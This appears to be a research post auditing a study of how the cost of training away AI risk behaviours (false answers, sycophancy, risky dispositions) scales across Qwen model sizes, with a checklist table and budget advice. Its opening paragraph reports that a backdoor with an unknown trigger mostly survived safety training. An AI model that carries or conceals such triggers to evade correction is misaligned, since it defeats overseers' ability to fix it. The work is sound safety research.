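A defender who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples at all five model sizes. Without the trigger, up to 4,096 examples removed the backdoor at only one size. This suggests that hidden behaviour can be hard to remove when the trigger is unknown. However, the backdoor was in a frozen adapter, which safety training could counteract but not edit, so it might be easier to remove from an ordinary model.

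Canale then registered a replication on Qwen3 base models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The exponent was −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for dispositions, and both met the rule for "scaling helps". He did not repeat the sycophancy test because only three sizes passed its competence check.

### Auditing the Qwen2.5 results

The Qwen2.5 models differ in depth, width and pretraining settings. Howe and colleagues add that Alibaba didn't release the family's pretraining data and that larger models generated much of that data. Canale therefore describes his trends as differences between checkpoints of one family, not as effects of size alone.

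Pretraining matters most for the truthfulness result because the largest model started close to the target of 10% false answers. It started at 12% and had to drop only 2 points, while the 0.5-billion-parameter model started at 53% and had to drop 43. Canale also tried setting the target at half of each model's starting rate. This raised the exponent to 0.57, from 0.09 for the original target measured the same way. The new exponent's interval ran from 0.10 to 1.00, so the verdict became undetermined. He didn't check for contamination, which could have lowered the larger models' starting rates.

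A cleaner test would start from models with matched pretraining. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) trained 255 models at matched compute budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations and found that groups of AI risk behaviours did not all follow one trend. But at 20 tokens per parameter, the largest of those budgets would train a model of only about 0.9 billion parameters.

As in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the adapters were smaller relative to the model at larger sizes. Their parameter count was just under 2% of the smallest model's but only 0.3% of the largest's. The learning rate was the same at every size. Full fine-tuning at three or four sizes, with a few learning rates at each, would show whether the exponent depends on these choices.

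The test format might have made correction look easier than it is. Both training and testing used questions with two lettered answers, so part of what a model learned could have been the format. Training on truthfulness also lowered risky dispositions by 16 points on average, which could reflect either a broader improvement or practice with such questions. But training against sycophancy used the same format and barely changed the other two risks, so practice alone doesn't fully explain the drop. Testing the trained models on open-ended questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

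The sycophancy result shows the danger of relying on one run. Canale used three seeds at most sizes but only one at 72 billion parameters, where correction took between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. The burden therefore appeared to rise sharply at the largest size. After seeing this, he ran two more seeds there, and both needed only 128 to 256 examples. The exponent fell from 0.89 to 0.83 and remained undetermined.

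Canale kept the registered analysis as his main result and reported the runs with extra seeds beside it. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) has a stricter policy, under which any recorded deviation makes every claim "descriptive only". This policy removes the temptation to add runs until the answer looks right. Canale's approach gives readers more information. It is reasonable here because he disclosed why he added the seeds and the verdict didn't change.

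The 2,000 sycophancy test items also came from only 55 questions. Allowing for this widened the interval to between 0.30 and 1.49.

The rising slopes are the main reason not to extend the favourable results to larger models. In curved fits that Canale had not preregistered, the estimated slope at 72 billion parameters is 1.15 for truthfulness and 0.99 for dispositions. The intervals are wide, but scaling may help only among the smaller models in the range. Much of the advantage of scale comes from the smallest model, partly because it lost too much general ability during correction and met the target in only one of six runs for these two risks.

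The same problem affects the Qwen3 replication. Dropping the smallest model raises the disposition exponent from 0.30 to 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.20. The truthfulness verdict on Qwen3 stays the same under both that check and the relative target, so the replication supports the truthfulness result more strongly than the disposition result.

### A table for judging any claim

The same kind of audit works for other studies. The last column gives a claim a researcher can still defend if the check can't be done.

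| Question | Sign of trouble | Check that would settle it | Weaker claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does "larger" mean? | no stated measure of size, or an undisclosed one | plot against both parameters and training compute | these named products differ |
| Did pretraining match? | data, tokens or teachers vary or are unknown | use a controlled suite | these checkpoints follow the trend |
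| Did post-training match? | the sample mixes base, chat or distilled models | give every size the same post-training | the models as released follow the trend |
| Does a pooled trend hold within families? | a few developers supply most large models | compare several sizes within each family | larger models in this sample score differently |
| Can every size do the test? | small models guess or give unreadable answers | try harmless items and several prompts | the trend holds for this prompt and the sizes that can follow it |
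| Could the models have practised the test? | public items, or training in the same format | use new, open-ended items | scores on this test change with size |
| Does the score mix ability with safety? | scores near a limit, or a target that some sizes almost meet at the start | report each part separately and try a relative target | the combined score or total cost changes |
| Does the grader work equally well at every size? | nobody checked it on the largest model | have people label a sample at each size | the grader flags fewer answers from some sizes |
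| Could chance in training explain the gap? | one run per size, especially at either end | repeat the training | these particular models differ |
| Does the trend continue? | few sizes, changing slopes, or one influential size | leave out each end and test a new size | this is the average trend over the tested range |
| Does the budget affect the verdict? | "cheaper" with no stated comparison | recalculate with fixed and growing budgets | the absolute cost changes by this factor |
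| Did the researchers set the rules first? | missing tests or unexplained changes | register the rule and collect new data | this is an exploratory result |

When we apply the table to Canale's disposition result, we can claim only that across Qwen2.5 checkpoints from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models generally needed fewer examples to meet a fixed target on two-choice questions when trained with one adapter recipe. The result doesn't show that this advantage continues at the top of the range or applies to open-ended conversations.

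### Where to spend a small budget first

Canale's project cost about $360 in computing, including development, so a team with a modest budget can afford a careful study of this kind. In the steps below, the checks that can stop a bad study come before the expensive runs.

1. Write down the estimand, the safety target and the result that would count against the claim, then register them. This costs almost nothing and prevents the most convenient changes later.
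2. Record the recipe of every candidate model. If it changes with size, choose another family or narrow the claim before paying for tests.
3. Run about 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts on the smallest and largest models, and read every reply. This can expose format failures, needless refusals and grading mistakes that thousands more prompts would only repeat. Keep these prompts out of the final test.
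4. Test at least five sizes on the same questions in several wordings. Once each score is reasonably precise, spend money on another size before adding more questions.
5. Repeat the training at every size. If the budget allows only one run of the largest model, consider leaving it out of the main fit and accepting a less precise estimate, because a single unusual result at the end can change the slope a lot.
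6. Repeat the study in a second family, starting with small models. Canale's 30 Qwen3 runs took 2.5 GPU hours, while his two extra runs at 72 billion parameters took 13.9.
7. Pay for larger models or additional risks last, when the earlier checks have shown that the measurements work.

A team that can only test released models can skip the repeated training and use the money for more families and human grading.
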